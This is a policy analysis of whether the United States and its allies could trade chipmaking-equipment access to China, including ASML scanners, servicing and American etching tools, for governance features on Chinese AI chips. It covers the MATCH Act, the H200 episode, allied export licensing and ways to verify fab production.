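Beijing has prepared for a cut-off by buying early and pushing fabs towards Chinese suppliers. China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to the industry body SEMI, and the number of immersion scanners in its fabs has more than doubled since the end of 2023. This stockpile makes new machines less valuable to China, particularly for AI chips, since Huawei needs only a small part of the scanners China already has. But China also has more machines that need parts and repairs, which probably makes servicing more valuable.

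Chinese officials use planning approvals to press chipmakers to buy domestic equipment. Reuters reported that officials had told chipmakers to show, through procurement tenders, that at least half the equipment for any new capacity would be Chinese-made. The government has not published the rule. Officials usually reject applications that fall short but are more lenient with advanced lines for which Chinese tools are scarce, according to TechRider's *China impune utilizarea a 50% echipamente locale în noile fabrici*, a Romanian account of the same report. One source told Reuters that the eventual aim was for fabs to use only Chinese equipment.

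The rule leaves plenty of room for foreign scanners. Lithography makes up about a quarter of spending on chipmaking equipment, so if officials measure the quota by spending, a fab could buy all its scanners abroad, spend as much again on other foreign tools, and still comply. Foreign makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools are more likely to lose sales, because fabs can meet the quota with Chinese versions of those tools. Reuters found that the rule was leading fabs to choose Chinese suppliers even where they could still buy foreign machines, so Beijing is already giving up some of the equipment that a deal would offer.

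### What the offer is worth, and for how long

The value of the offer depends on how tight the controls are. On 4 December 2026, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that congressional leaders had agreed to put the MATCH Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The bill was not yet law. Legislators had softened the act's servicing provision to require American permission for servicing restricted tools rather than ban it outright.

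Suppose a ban on immersion scanners takes effect at the start of 2027, Chinese fabs would otherwise have kept buying about 90 a year, and Chinese firms make 20 a year until they reach volume production. China would then be short about 70 scanners a year. The table shows how many scanners an offer could still supply before Chinese machines made up the shortfall, depending on when the offer came and which end of UBS's range proved right.

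| When sales resume | Chinese volume production in mid-2028 | Chinese volume production in mid-2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | about 105 scanners | about 315 scanners |
| Early 2028 | about 35 | about 245 |
| Early 2029 | 0 | about 175 |

The machines in the top row would cost roughly $9.5 billion to $28 billion at the price of close to $90 million that TNW gives for an immersion scanner, or about $8 billion to $23 billion if all of them were NXT:1980i scanners at the lower price that the CTS figures imply. A ban could cost China more than that, because each missing scanner could leave about three times its price in other equipment idle. The Economist notes that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips and could not expand that production without new DUV machines. But the rate of 90 a year includes a lot of stockpiling, so normal demand is probably lower.

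A one-year delay removes two-thirds of the offer's value if UBS's early date is right, but less than a quarter if the late date is right. CNAS estimates that governance features would take 18 months to four years to develop, so a Chinese designer who began in early 2027 would finish between mid-2028 and early 2031, almost exactly when UBS expects Chinese scanners to arrive in volume. If China had to finish the chips before it received any tools, it might no longer need the tools.

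The table groups all immersion scanners together, although they differ in accuracy. A Chinese machine with the accuracy of a 2008 model could be good enough for car chips but give poor yields at 7 nm. Foreign scanners for advanced chips would probably stay valuable for some years longer. But more immersion scanners would not let China make much denser chips. David Dai of Bernstein told The Economist that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

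### Would selling tools slow China's own toolmakers?

American supporters of a trade might also hope that it would slow China's development of its own machines. If fabs could buy freely from ASML, they would have less reason to use an unproven Chinese scanner, and Aishengna would take longer to improve. Writing about the MATCH Act, The Economist argues that a ban would hurt Western firms and speed up China's search for alternatives. Peter Wennink, then the head of ASML, predicted in 2023 that China would develop the machines itself if it could not buy them. The Dutch government also opposes the bill, but its recent arguments have mostly been about sovereignty. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing in November 2026 that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, according to People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*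 (2026).

The best evidence for The Economist's view comes from inside the Chinese industry. A toolmaker improves by putting its machines in a working fab and fixing what goes wrong, so it needs customers who will accept early failures. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC used to prefer American equipment and rarely gave Chinese firms a chance, until the 2023 restrictions left it no choice. The consultant Paul Triolo argues in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that the controls led Chinese fabs to switch quickly to domestic tools, and that leading Chinese toolmakers now compete with American ones outside China as well.

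Sales to China also fund research at ASML and its peers, which helps keep them ahead. A ban on servicing could backfire, according to @lithos_graphein, whom The Economist cites. Aishengna could hire ASML's former engineers in China, take apart ASML's scanners and study the data in them.

Egan and Nie of CNAS reply that continued sales also help China become self-sufficient, because its engineers learn from the tools. They also point out that Beijing made chip production a priority in its 2015 industrial strategy, well before the main controls. On this view, China would be trying to replace foreign tools whatever the United States did, and selling it more of them would make that easier.

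Gilli and colleagues' work on EUV gives a reason to discount both arguments in the case of lithography. They argue that owning a machine, having its blueprints or hiring some of its engineers conveys only a fraction of what a maker needs to know. Most of the rest comes from decades of testing, failures and work with suppliers. China has had ASML's immersion scanners for well over a decade without matching them, which suggests that importing scanners is a slow way to learn to build them. A ban would not provide the missing experience either. It would give Chinese firms more motivation and customers, which probably helps more with etching tools than with scanners.

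Econometric studies don't settle this. The one Triolo cites is a 2024 study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York of American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, based on how far their share prices moved from what the wider market would predict, and many cut ties even with Chinese customers the controls did not cover. This is good evidence that controls are costly for American firms, but the study covers many kinds of product and does not measure the progress of Chinese toolmakers.

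There appears to be no comparable study of the Chinese side, and one would be hard to do because several events could each explain why fabs now buy more Chinese tools. American controls tightened in 2022 and 2023, China's main chip investment fund raised another 344 billion yuan (about $49 billion) in 2024, and the half-Chinese rule followed in 2025.

The half-Chinese rule makes the dispute less important for this bargain. Beijing can guarantee its toolmakers customers whether or not foreign machines are available, and has done so while many were still on sale. American officials should therefore not count on the offer to slow Chinese toolmakers much.

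### What Beijing says it wants

China's public demands go well beyond specific machines. When a House committee advanced the MATCH Act in April 2026, the commerce ministry warned of supply chain disruption and promised "resolute and necessary measures" to protect Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China warns against U.S. export control bills, vows to defend firms' interests*, 2026). In June, ministry spokesperson He Yongqian urged the United States to correct its "wrong practices" and stop discriminating against China (Xinhua, *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply*, 2026).

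The ministry objected again in November, after Washington restricted Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes it as saying that the new rules departed from a consensus between the two presidents. The ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked to settle differences through consultation.

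The ministry did not name a tool it wanted to buy in any of these statements, or suggest what China might give in return. It considers the controls an abuse, so China will find it awkward to make concessions to have them removed. It may still do so in private, as when it traded magnet licences for chip-design software in 2025. But governance features would be a more visible concession than magnet licences, and harder to take back quietly.

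### What happened to the H200

The closest recent test of China's demand for foreign technology is the H200, an older Nvidia accelerator that is still better for training AI models than anything Chinese firms make. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, part of the reasoning in Washington was that controlled access could slow China's push to make its own chips.

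Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), citing Reuters. But in January 2026 Chinese customs told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told technology firms not to buy them unless necessary. Reuters' sources did not know whether Beijing meant to protect Chinese chipmakers or to gain leverage in talks with Washington. Officials had earlier considered making firms buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200, much like the rule for fabs, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

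Beijing relented a little in August 2026, letting in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. By November several big internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong awaiting import approval. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that the price of a server with eight H200s on China's unofficial market had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan ($900,000).

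On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China and gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October. At $27,000 each, that is at most about 89,000 H200s, less than a twentieth of what Chinese firms had ordered. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped. Beijing's limits therefore explain most of the gap between orders and sales.

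American politics probably explains the final halt. Congress was pressing Nvidia over its exports, and an analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought the company was trying to reassure regulators.

China kept importing ASML's scanners in large numbers while it was turning away H200s, so its rejection of those chips doesn't mean it would turn down chipmaking tools as well. Imported H200s take sales from Huawei, while imported scanners help SMIC make more of Huawei's chips. Both policies seem to follow from China's aim of making its own chips as soon as it can.

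That aim makes it harder to get China to put governance features on its chips, which is its half of the bargain. Beijing let its leading AI companies go short of computing power rather than become more dependent on American hardware, so the companies' wishes are a poor guide to what the state would accept. It is also wary of governance features. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American proposals for location tracking. Putting similar functions into Huawei's chips at Washington's request would be a much larger concession than buying an American chip that might contain them.

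The episode also gives Chinese officials a reason to doubt American promises of access. The Commerce Department opened the way for H200 licences in January 2026, and by mid-November the only supplier had stopped shipping. Chinese officials would have to assume that an offer of tools could also end within months, so they would probably value a scanner delivered now far more than a promise to sell or service scanners later.

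## Whose permission would the offer need?

No single government could make the whole offer. The United States can license American etching and deposition tools on its own. Immersion scanners need a Dutch or Japanese export licence, and the United States can block those sales but cannot require them. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which would make almost any sale of advanced tools a real concession and take away much of the president's power to grant one.

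### What Washington controls

The Commerce Department controls chipmaking tools by type and by customer. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to ship listed tools, or parts for them, to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. They also need one to supply companies on the Entity List, which names foreign firms the department considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, SMIC since 2020 and YMTC since 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Officials have to consider each subsidiary separately, which leaves gaps. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that the memory maker CXMT was not on the list and could still buy American tools.

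American citizens and permanent residents also need a licence to help a Chinese fab make advanced chips, although the department later exempted those who work for companies based in allied countries.

Then there are tools that other countries make. The American claim over foreign goods made with American technology rests on the foreign direct product rule, which the Commerce Department extended to chipmaking tools in December 2024. It exempted tools from the Netherlands, Japan and some other countries, on the understanding that those governments would run their own controls. As a result, allied companies can do things in China that American ones cannot. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (which makes measuring tools) may not service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

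Washington could make one version of the offer alone. It could let Lam and Applied Materials sell SMIC etching and deposition tools for its 7 nm lines and send engineers to maintain them. SMIC cannot legally buy the tools or the servicing now, and a shortage of such tools has probably held it back more than a shortage of scanners. The allies would have no formal say, though they would be furious to see American firms return to a market that Washington was pressing their own firms to leave.

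### Dutch licences for ASML

The Dutch government has restricted ASML's exports in stages. In 2018 it licensed the company to ship an EUV scanner to a Chinese customer, but it let the licence lapse in 2019, after American lobbying, and has never renewed it. In September 2023 it began to require licences for the NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners. The following month Washington claimed authority over two slightly older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when bound for advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch took over licensing those two models in September 2024, so ASML applies to The Hague instead of Washington to export them.

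The Dutch government can also revoke a licence after granting it. At the start of 2024, ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence to ship NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i scanners, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. Beijing would remember this if the Netherlands offered scanners under a deal.

### Japan's list

Japan's controls took effect in July 2023, a few months after the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to align their rules. They cover 23 kinds of equipment, for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. The list does not mention China, but exporters need an individual licence from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry for any destination outside a group of about 40 friendly countries and regions, and China is not in the group.

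Nikon is the only company besides ASML that sells more than a few immersion scanners. If ASML's 131 machines in 2025 were about 90% of the world total, Nikon shipped roughly 15. That is too few to replace the 90 or so scanners a year that China has been buying from ASML. Nikon could supply an offer of ten, but that would take most of a year's output.

Tokyo Electron matters more. It competes with Lam and Applied Materials in etching and deposition, and it makes most of the world's coater-developers, the machines that spread photoresist on a wafer and wash it off after exposure. Fabs connect one to each scanner, so a Dutch offer of scanners would probably need Japanese equipment too. Despite the 2023 list, China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from about a quarter in the year before the controls to more than 40% in 2024, because Chinese fabs bought large numbers of tools for older kinds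 of chip, which the list mostly does not cover. ChinaTalk adds that Japan, like the Netherlands, lets its companies service machines in Chinese fabs that they could no longer sell there.

Japan is also more exposed to Chinese pressure than the Netherlands. Its relations with China have been poor since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. In June 2026 China put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watch list (Hsiao 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). In September it began demanding deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to make thin films. Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade, so the measure will also raise costs for Chinese chipmakers (Chan and Yamaguchi 2026,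 *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). This suggests that Beijing would accept some harm to its own industry to punish Tokyo for tighter controls.

### Germany's part

Germany makes no scanners, but every ASML scanner depends on lenses or mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Because Zeiss ships them to the Netherlands, within the European Union, Germany has no formal veto over a finished machine going to China. It would have a say over replacement optics shipped directly to China. CNAS counts Germany among the countries whose cooperation the MATCH Act would require. The bill's definition of an allied supplier includes countries that make key components, and the House committee's version names optics and lasers as possible key components.

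### How the MATCH Act would work

Two full versions of the bill are public. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is the bill that four senators from both parties introduced in April. The U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) is the text that went before the House Foreign Affairs Committee later that month. Both follow the same steps:

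1. American agencies list the tools that China cannot make in comparable quality and volume, and the Chinese fabs that make advanced chips.
2. American diplomats ask each allied country that makes such tools to adopt controls with the same effect as the American ones.
3. By a deadline, the agencies tell Congress which allies have done so.
4. Where an ally has not, the Commerce Department applies American controls directly to that country's exports, either by claiming authority over the tools or by restricting the American parts inside them.

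Those parts make the fourth step a credible threat. Many of ASML's DUV light sources come from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML owns. According to ChinaTalk, a toolmaker that defied the rules could lose access to American technology and face fines or the seizure of assets.

The two versions differ on several points that matter for a bargain with China.

| | Senate bill | House committee text |
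|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days after enactment | 240 days |
| One-time extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Licences for covered tools | policy of denial | presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered fabs | licence needed, with a policy of denial | licence needed |
| Expiry | none | after five years |

A presumption of denial means that officials normally refuse a licence but may make exceptions, while a policy of denial leaves them little or no room to do so. ChinaTalk calls the two versions identical in substance. That is fair as a description of their aims, but less so for applicants, who have a better chance of an exception under a presumption of denial.

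Both versions cover immersion scanners going anywhere in China. The House text does this by citing an existing American control on DUV scanners, but it apparently omits that control's threshold for how accurately a machine aligns one layer with another, so it would cover older models too. The Senate bill also names cryogenic etching tools, cobalt deposition tools and the machines that make the vertical connections in stacked memory. Tom's Hardware reports that an amendment removed the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools from the House bill.

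The restrictions are broader for China's advanced fabs and the facilities of SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, extending to nearly everything made with American technology. The House text includes the three companies only where American controls already applied to them at the start of 2026. The Senate version adds Hua Hong and Huawei, along with their subsidiaries and joint ventures. Both versions also cover Chinese toolmakers, which could delay Aishengna's immersion scanner because it relies on Japanese parts. Fabs in China that foreign companies already own and run, such as Samsung's, are exempt.

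The extension is the only waiver in either version. The agencies can use it only if they certify that the ally is taking concrete steps towards equivalent controls, and they must explain to Congress how they are preventing stockpiling in the meantime. Neither version has a provision for relaxing the controls in return for something from China.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The MATCH Act was not law as of 4 December 2026. Eastland reported that day that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to put it into the annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips. Negotiators had not yet published the final text. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it.

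The reporting suggests that the final version is closer to the House committee's. Its softened servicing provision resembles the House text and is milder than the Senate's. The Economist, in the Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, wrote that allies would have eight months (about 240 days) to comply.

If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, a 240-day deadline would fall on 17 August 2027, and a 60-day extension would move it to 16 October. If the Dutch government kept licensing sales until the deadline, China could buy about 60 more scanners at the pace of 2024 and 2025, or about 75 with the extension. Each scanner it bought would reduce what it would later give up to get more.

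### The offer before and after the bill

What counts as a concession depends on whether the bill passes.

| Item | Under the rules of early December 2026 | If the MATCH Act passes |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980i scanners for unrestricted fabs | Little to offer, because the Dutch already license some sales | A real concession |
| Scanners for SMIC's advanced lines | A real concession that the Dutch and the Americans would both have to accept | Probably impossible without a change in the law |
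| American etching and deposition tools for those lines | A real concession that Washington could make alone | Probably impossible without a change in the law |
| Servicing ASML and Tokyo Electron machines | Nothing to offer, because it already goes on | A real concession that needs American permission |

Under current rules, China can buy ordinary immersion scanners without promising anything about Huawei's chips, so Washington and The Hague would have to let SMIC's restricted fabs buy something they cannot get now. Those fabs make AI chips, so this would be the most dangerous version of the offer.

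The bill would reverse this. If ordinary scanners and even repair visits needed a licence that officials normally refused, each licence would be worth something to Beijing, and the sellers could make smaller concessions. But the bill would also limit the president's ability to grant those licences.

Servicing may be the exception, and the final text could decide whether an administration has anything to offer. If that text requires a licence for servicing without telling officials to refuse it, the Commerce Department could approve a year of maintenance on SMIC's scanners when China met its side of a deal, and stop approving it when China did not. The House text is ambiguous. It simply requires a licence for servicing, but a later clause on reports to Congress has the agencies certify that they review servicing applications under "the same standard", which seems to refer to the presumption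 of denial for tools in the clause before it.

### What the allies stand to lose

China's share of ASML's sales depends on whether servicing is counted. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in 2025 China provided 29.1% of ASML's total net sales, which include both machines and servicing, and that the company expects about 20% in 2026. China's share of equipment sales alone rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to The Economist, which also notes that Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron earn a larger share of their revenue in China than ASML does.

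China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's 2025 net sales of €32.7 billion, or about €9.5 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk from the bill at up to $9 billion, which is most of ASML's annual sales in China. The real loss would probably be smaller, because unrestricted Chinese fabs could still buy the older scanners that work without water, and customers elsewhere are short of machines. CNAS similarly calls the lost revenue manageable, given how fast chipmakers in other countries are building fabs.

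The Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH act in November, citing sovereignty as well as the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). A week later, Foreign Minister Berendsen told reporters in Beijing, "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed." The European Commission also opposes the bill, but it cannot approve or refuse scanner exports itself because member states issue the licences.

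Allies are also frustrated, according to CNAS, at giving up Chinese revenue while American firms remain free to sell some AI chips there. In January 2026, the Commerce Department moved Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). An ally could fairly ask why ASML's older scanners should face a stricter rule than the H200.

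The complaint was losing some of its force by December. Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China, and the AI Overwatch Act, one of the two chip bills in the defence package, would bar sales of its more advanced Blackwell chips there for at least 18 months. Trading tools for governance features could revive the complaint in a different form, because Washington would have told its allies to stop selling for security reasons and would then use access to their products to get something it wanted. A Dutch minister might accept this if ASML got its sales back and the Netherlands had some say over what inspectors learned from the chips. Otherwise, the United States would appear to be pursuing its own diplomatic goals at ASML's expense.

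### Could an ally veto or undercut the offer?

The Netherlands and Japan could each veto the part of the offer that involves equipment made there. The United States cannot deliver an ASML scanner if the Dutch government refuses the export licence, and the foreign direct product rule would not help because it can only stop sales.

The Dutch government seems unlikely to refuse, given how hard it has fought to keep the sales going. Japan is harder to predict. Tokyo Electron would welcome the business, but the Japanese government is openly at odds with Beijing over Taiwan and has good reason to worry about what else SMIC would make with the tools. It might also object if it thought the checks were too weak.

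The bigger danger is that allies undercut the offer. Suppose Washington offers SMIC American etching tools on condition that Huawei's next accelerator has location verification. If the Netherlands keeps licensing the NXT:1980i to car-chip fabs, and Tokyo Electron keeps selling them etching tools, Beijing can move older machines and production steps around within its state-owned industry and get much of the benefit without changing any chip. This could happen without bad faith, if each government just followed its own rules.

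The MATCH Act would do much to prevent this, because every seller would face roughly the same limits. It would do less to help the allies make a joint offer. For that, the Americans, Dutch and Japanese would have to agree on which features to demand, who checks them and how many machines each country's firms could sell in return. The three governments reached an agreement in 2023, but it was to restrict sales. Sharing out permitted sales would be a different kind of negotiation, in which ASML and Nikon, for example, would both want the scanner orders.

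The House text adds another obstacle. If an ally adopts matching controls, the United States may lift its controls on that ally's exports. But if the agencies find that the ally has since "materially weakened" its controls, including through the way it handles licences, they must reimpose the American ones within 60 days. A Dutch government that licensed scanners for SMIC as part of a deal with China would seem to have done that, even if the White House had asked for the licences. The agencies work for the president and could decline to make the finding, though the lawmakers who wrote the clause would certainly notice that they had.

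### What a president could promise

Under the rules of early December 2026, a president can relax tool controls quickly because most of them are Commerce Department regulations. The best precedent is the suspension of the affiliates rule. On 29 September 2025, the department extended Entity List restrictions to unlisted companies at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October, China announced broad new controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to de-escalate. The Commerce Department suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and China suspended its October controls for about the same period.

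Washington therefore traded away a control on Chinese chip firms six weeks after creating it, without a vote in Congress. Each side could also restore what it had suspended, so neither had to trust the other much. Governance features do not fit this pattern well. CNAS estimates that they would take at least 18 months to develop, so a one-year suspension would end before Huawei had made any chips with them. SMIC could buy tools during that year and keep them after the suspension ended.

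The episode also shows how allies can suffer from a dispute they did not start. The affiliates rule would have covered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese owner was on the Entity List. The day after the rule came out, the Dutch government invoked emergency powers over the company. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and European carmakers began to run short of parts. Part of the solution came from the deal between Washington and Beijing, when the White House announced that China would let the exports resume. After this, the Dutch government will probably want a say before ASML's scanners become part of another such deal.

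The MATCH Act would rule out such a quick exchange for most tools. A president can suspend a regulation, but can suspend a statute only if the statute allows it. ChinaTalk concludes that no future administration could unilaterally reverse the controls. This slightly overstates the effect of the House text, which expires after five years and allows exceptions to its presumption of denial for fabs outside the advanced group. Still, a president who wanted to sell scanners to SMIC in 2028 would almost certainly need Congress to amend the law.

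Congress could write an exception for accelerators with governance features, drawing on the other chip bill in the defence package. That bill, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Lawmakers who want location tracking on American chips might also want it on Chinese chips. There is no sign that any of them has suggested linking the two bills, and the mood in early December was against concessions of any kind.

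The timing is awkward for such an offer. The original one-year terms of the 2025 truce ran to 9 and 10 November 2026. Trump and Xi are expected to meet in December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit near Miami and Congress is due to vote on the defence bill. Trump could agree to relax tool controls at that meeting and then receive a bill that forbids it. He could veto the bill, as he did the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode that veto within ten days.

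## How could access be tied to the chip features and checked?

ASML could send scanners to China fairly soon, but Chinese designers would still have to develop the governance features, so the sellers would have to decide how much equipment to deliver before there were any chips to inspect. They would also need to check whether Chinese fabs were putting the features into all their new accelerators or only the ones they showed inspectors.

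### Four ways to link tools to chips

| Link | Who moves first | What the sellers check | What they can do if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools up front for a promise | The sellers | Whether later chips have the features | Refuse further sales |
| Deliveries in stages | China, at each stage | Prototypes, then the share of new accelerators with the features | Hold back the next delivery |
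| Tools only for registered fabs | The fab, by registering and admitting inspectors | Where the tools are and what the fab makes | Strike the fab off the register and stop supplying it |
| Servicing renewed each year | The sellers in the first year, then China before each renewal | A year's evidence about new chips | Decline to renew |

If the sellers broke their side of the deal, China could respond in much the same way under any of these designs, by leaving the features out of its next chips.

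Handing over the tools up front is the simplest design but the riskiest for the sellers, because SMIC would still have the scanners if the features never came. At the cautious CTS rate, ten scanners could support about a million Ascend 910Cs a year, if the fab had enough of everything else. Over the 18 months to four years that CNAS expects the features to take, that would be 1.5 to 4 million accelerators without the features.

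Staged deliveries would reduce what each side has at risk. If the offer were ten scanners, the sellers could ship two when an agreed laboratory confirms that a Huawei prototype answers location checks correctly, three more after SMIC has made 50,000 accelerators with the features, and the last five once such chips make up 90% of a year's output. The last condition is the hardest to check. Huawei might show inspectors 900,000 chips with the features and admit to 100,000 without them, for a share of 90%. If it had actually made 600,000 without them, the share would be 60%, and inspectors could only discover this by estimating China's total output. Staging also pushes most deliveries towards 2028 or later, when Chinese scanners may be making them less valuable.

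A register of approved fabs would give inspectors a list of places to visit. But SMIC could put new scanners in a registered fab and use the older ones they freed elsewhere, so the register would have to cover every Chinese fab that can make AI chips. Inspectors would also need to know who was placing the orders, which Washington has had trouble establishing at the packaging stage. 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the Commerce Department had sharply narrowed a fast track for approved packaging firms, to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries.

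Renewing servicing each year best suits the features' slow development because the conditions can start small. China could submit design documents in the first year, test chips in the second, and evidence about its whole output after that. The sellers would never provide more than a year's maintenance before China had to meet the next condition. This arrangement works only if servicing requires permission, which for ASML and Tokyo Electron depends on the MATCH Act.

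The United States already uses yearly renewal for foreign-owned fabs in China. The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix could once send American tools to their Chinese factories under long-term exemptions, but the United States replaced these with annual licences for 2026, according to Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China*. These licences cover new tools and are not tied to chip features, but they show that the Commerce Department can run a system of yearly renewals.

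They may also have encouraged buying ahead. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported that both companies were raising equipment spending at their Chinese plants through 2027 even as future access became less predictable. Analysts cited in Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026) attributed the upgrades to competition and demand from AI, so uncertainty about licences explains at most part of the spending. Still, a Chinese fab with one year of guaranteed servicing would have good reason to stockpile spare parts. The sellers would need to limit the parts that each licence covers, perhaps by supplying a new part only when the fab returns the old one.

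### Inspecting fabs and tools

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) contains the most detailed proposals for checking production. The proposals are meant for a broad agreement between states, run by an international body, but most would also work for a trade of equipment for chip features.

The body would keep registers of AI chips, data centres, fabs and some kinds of chipmaking tool. Inspectors would visit fabs at random to check that no production line was making unregistered AI chips. They would also pick tools from the register and check that each was in use on its declared line at its declared fab. If an NXT:1980i was registered to a 28 nm line in Shanghai, for example, an inspector would go to that line, match the serial number and watch the machine work.

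This would make it hard to move a scanner secretly, but it would not reveal that a scanner on its declared line was processing half-finished wafers from another fab. To detect that, an inspector would also need the fab's production records and a way to verify them.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. They also want firms to document every transfer of components, so that inspectors can follow a batch of chips from fab to data centre. They rate fab inspections as highly feasible and think inspections could begin in under a year, but that estimate assumes strong political will on all sides, which is missing here. Ansari also says governments could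 use physical inspection now, but warns that it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors check that a fab stays under a maximum number of chips, makes only authorised designs, and builds governance features to specification. The trade would depend on all three checks, because without a cap, or at least a reliable count, inspectors could confirm that the chips they examined have the features but not that all of China's new chips do.

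Few proposals combine such inspections with control of the tools. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include fab inspections and two others include export controls on fab equipment. MIRI's later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), comes closest to combining them. It would track chips from fabrication through testing and packaging, stop AI chip production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor, and require the United States and China to agree before anyone transferred chipmaking tools.

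The draft's precedent for monitoring factories is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. It allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile plants, where inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. Chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles. One person can lift a standard carrier of 25 wafers, which, at 32 good dies per wafer, could hold the logic dies for 400 Ascend 910Cs.

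Inspectors also have to expect staged evidence. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly smuggled servers to China and set up non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial numbers, for inspectors to find. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A fab could similarly run a line that makes accelerators with the features only when inspectors are present. Avellar and Grunewald also point to Iraq, where the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared nuclear sites and missed a secret weapons programme. The agency has since used a much wider range of information about each country.

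### Locking the tools to a design

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that manufacturing equipment could be locked to a single approved chip design. To switch to another design, the fab would need a representative of the international body to authorise the change on each machine. On a scanner, software might prevent a mask from loading unless the body had signed its identification code.

The mask lock is proposed mainly for making guarantee processors, the auxiliary chips that would be sealed in with each accelerator. A factory could make the same guarantee processor for years, but SMIC's advanced lines make phone processors as well as accelerators and change designs often. Inspectors would therefore have to approve a steady flow of new masks, and would probably see much of Huawei's unreleased work. The fab might also put an approved code on an unapproved mask. The lock could also hardly work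 on etching tools, which do not use masks.

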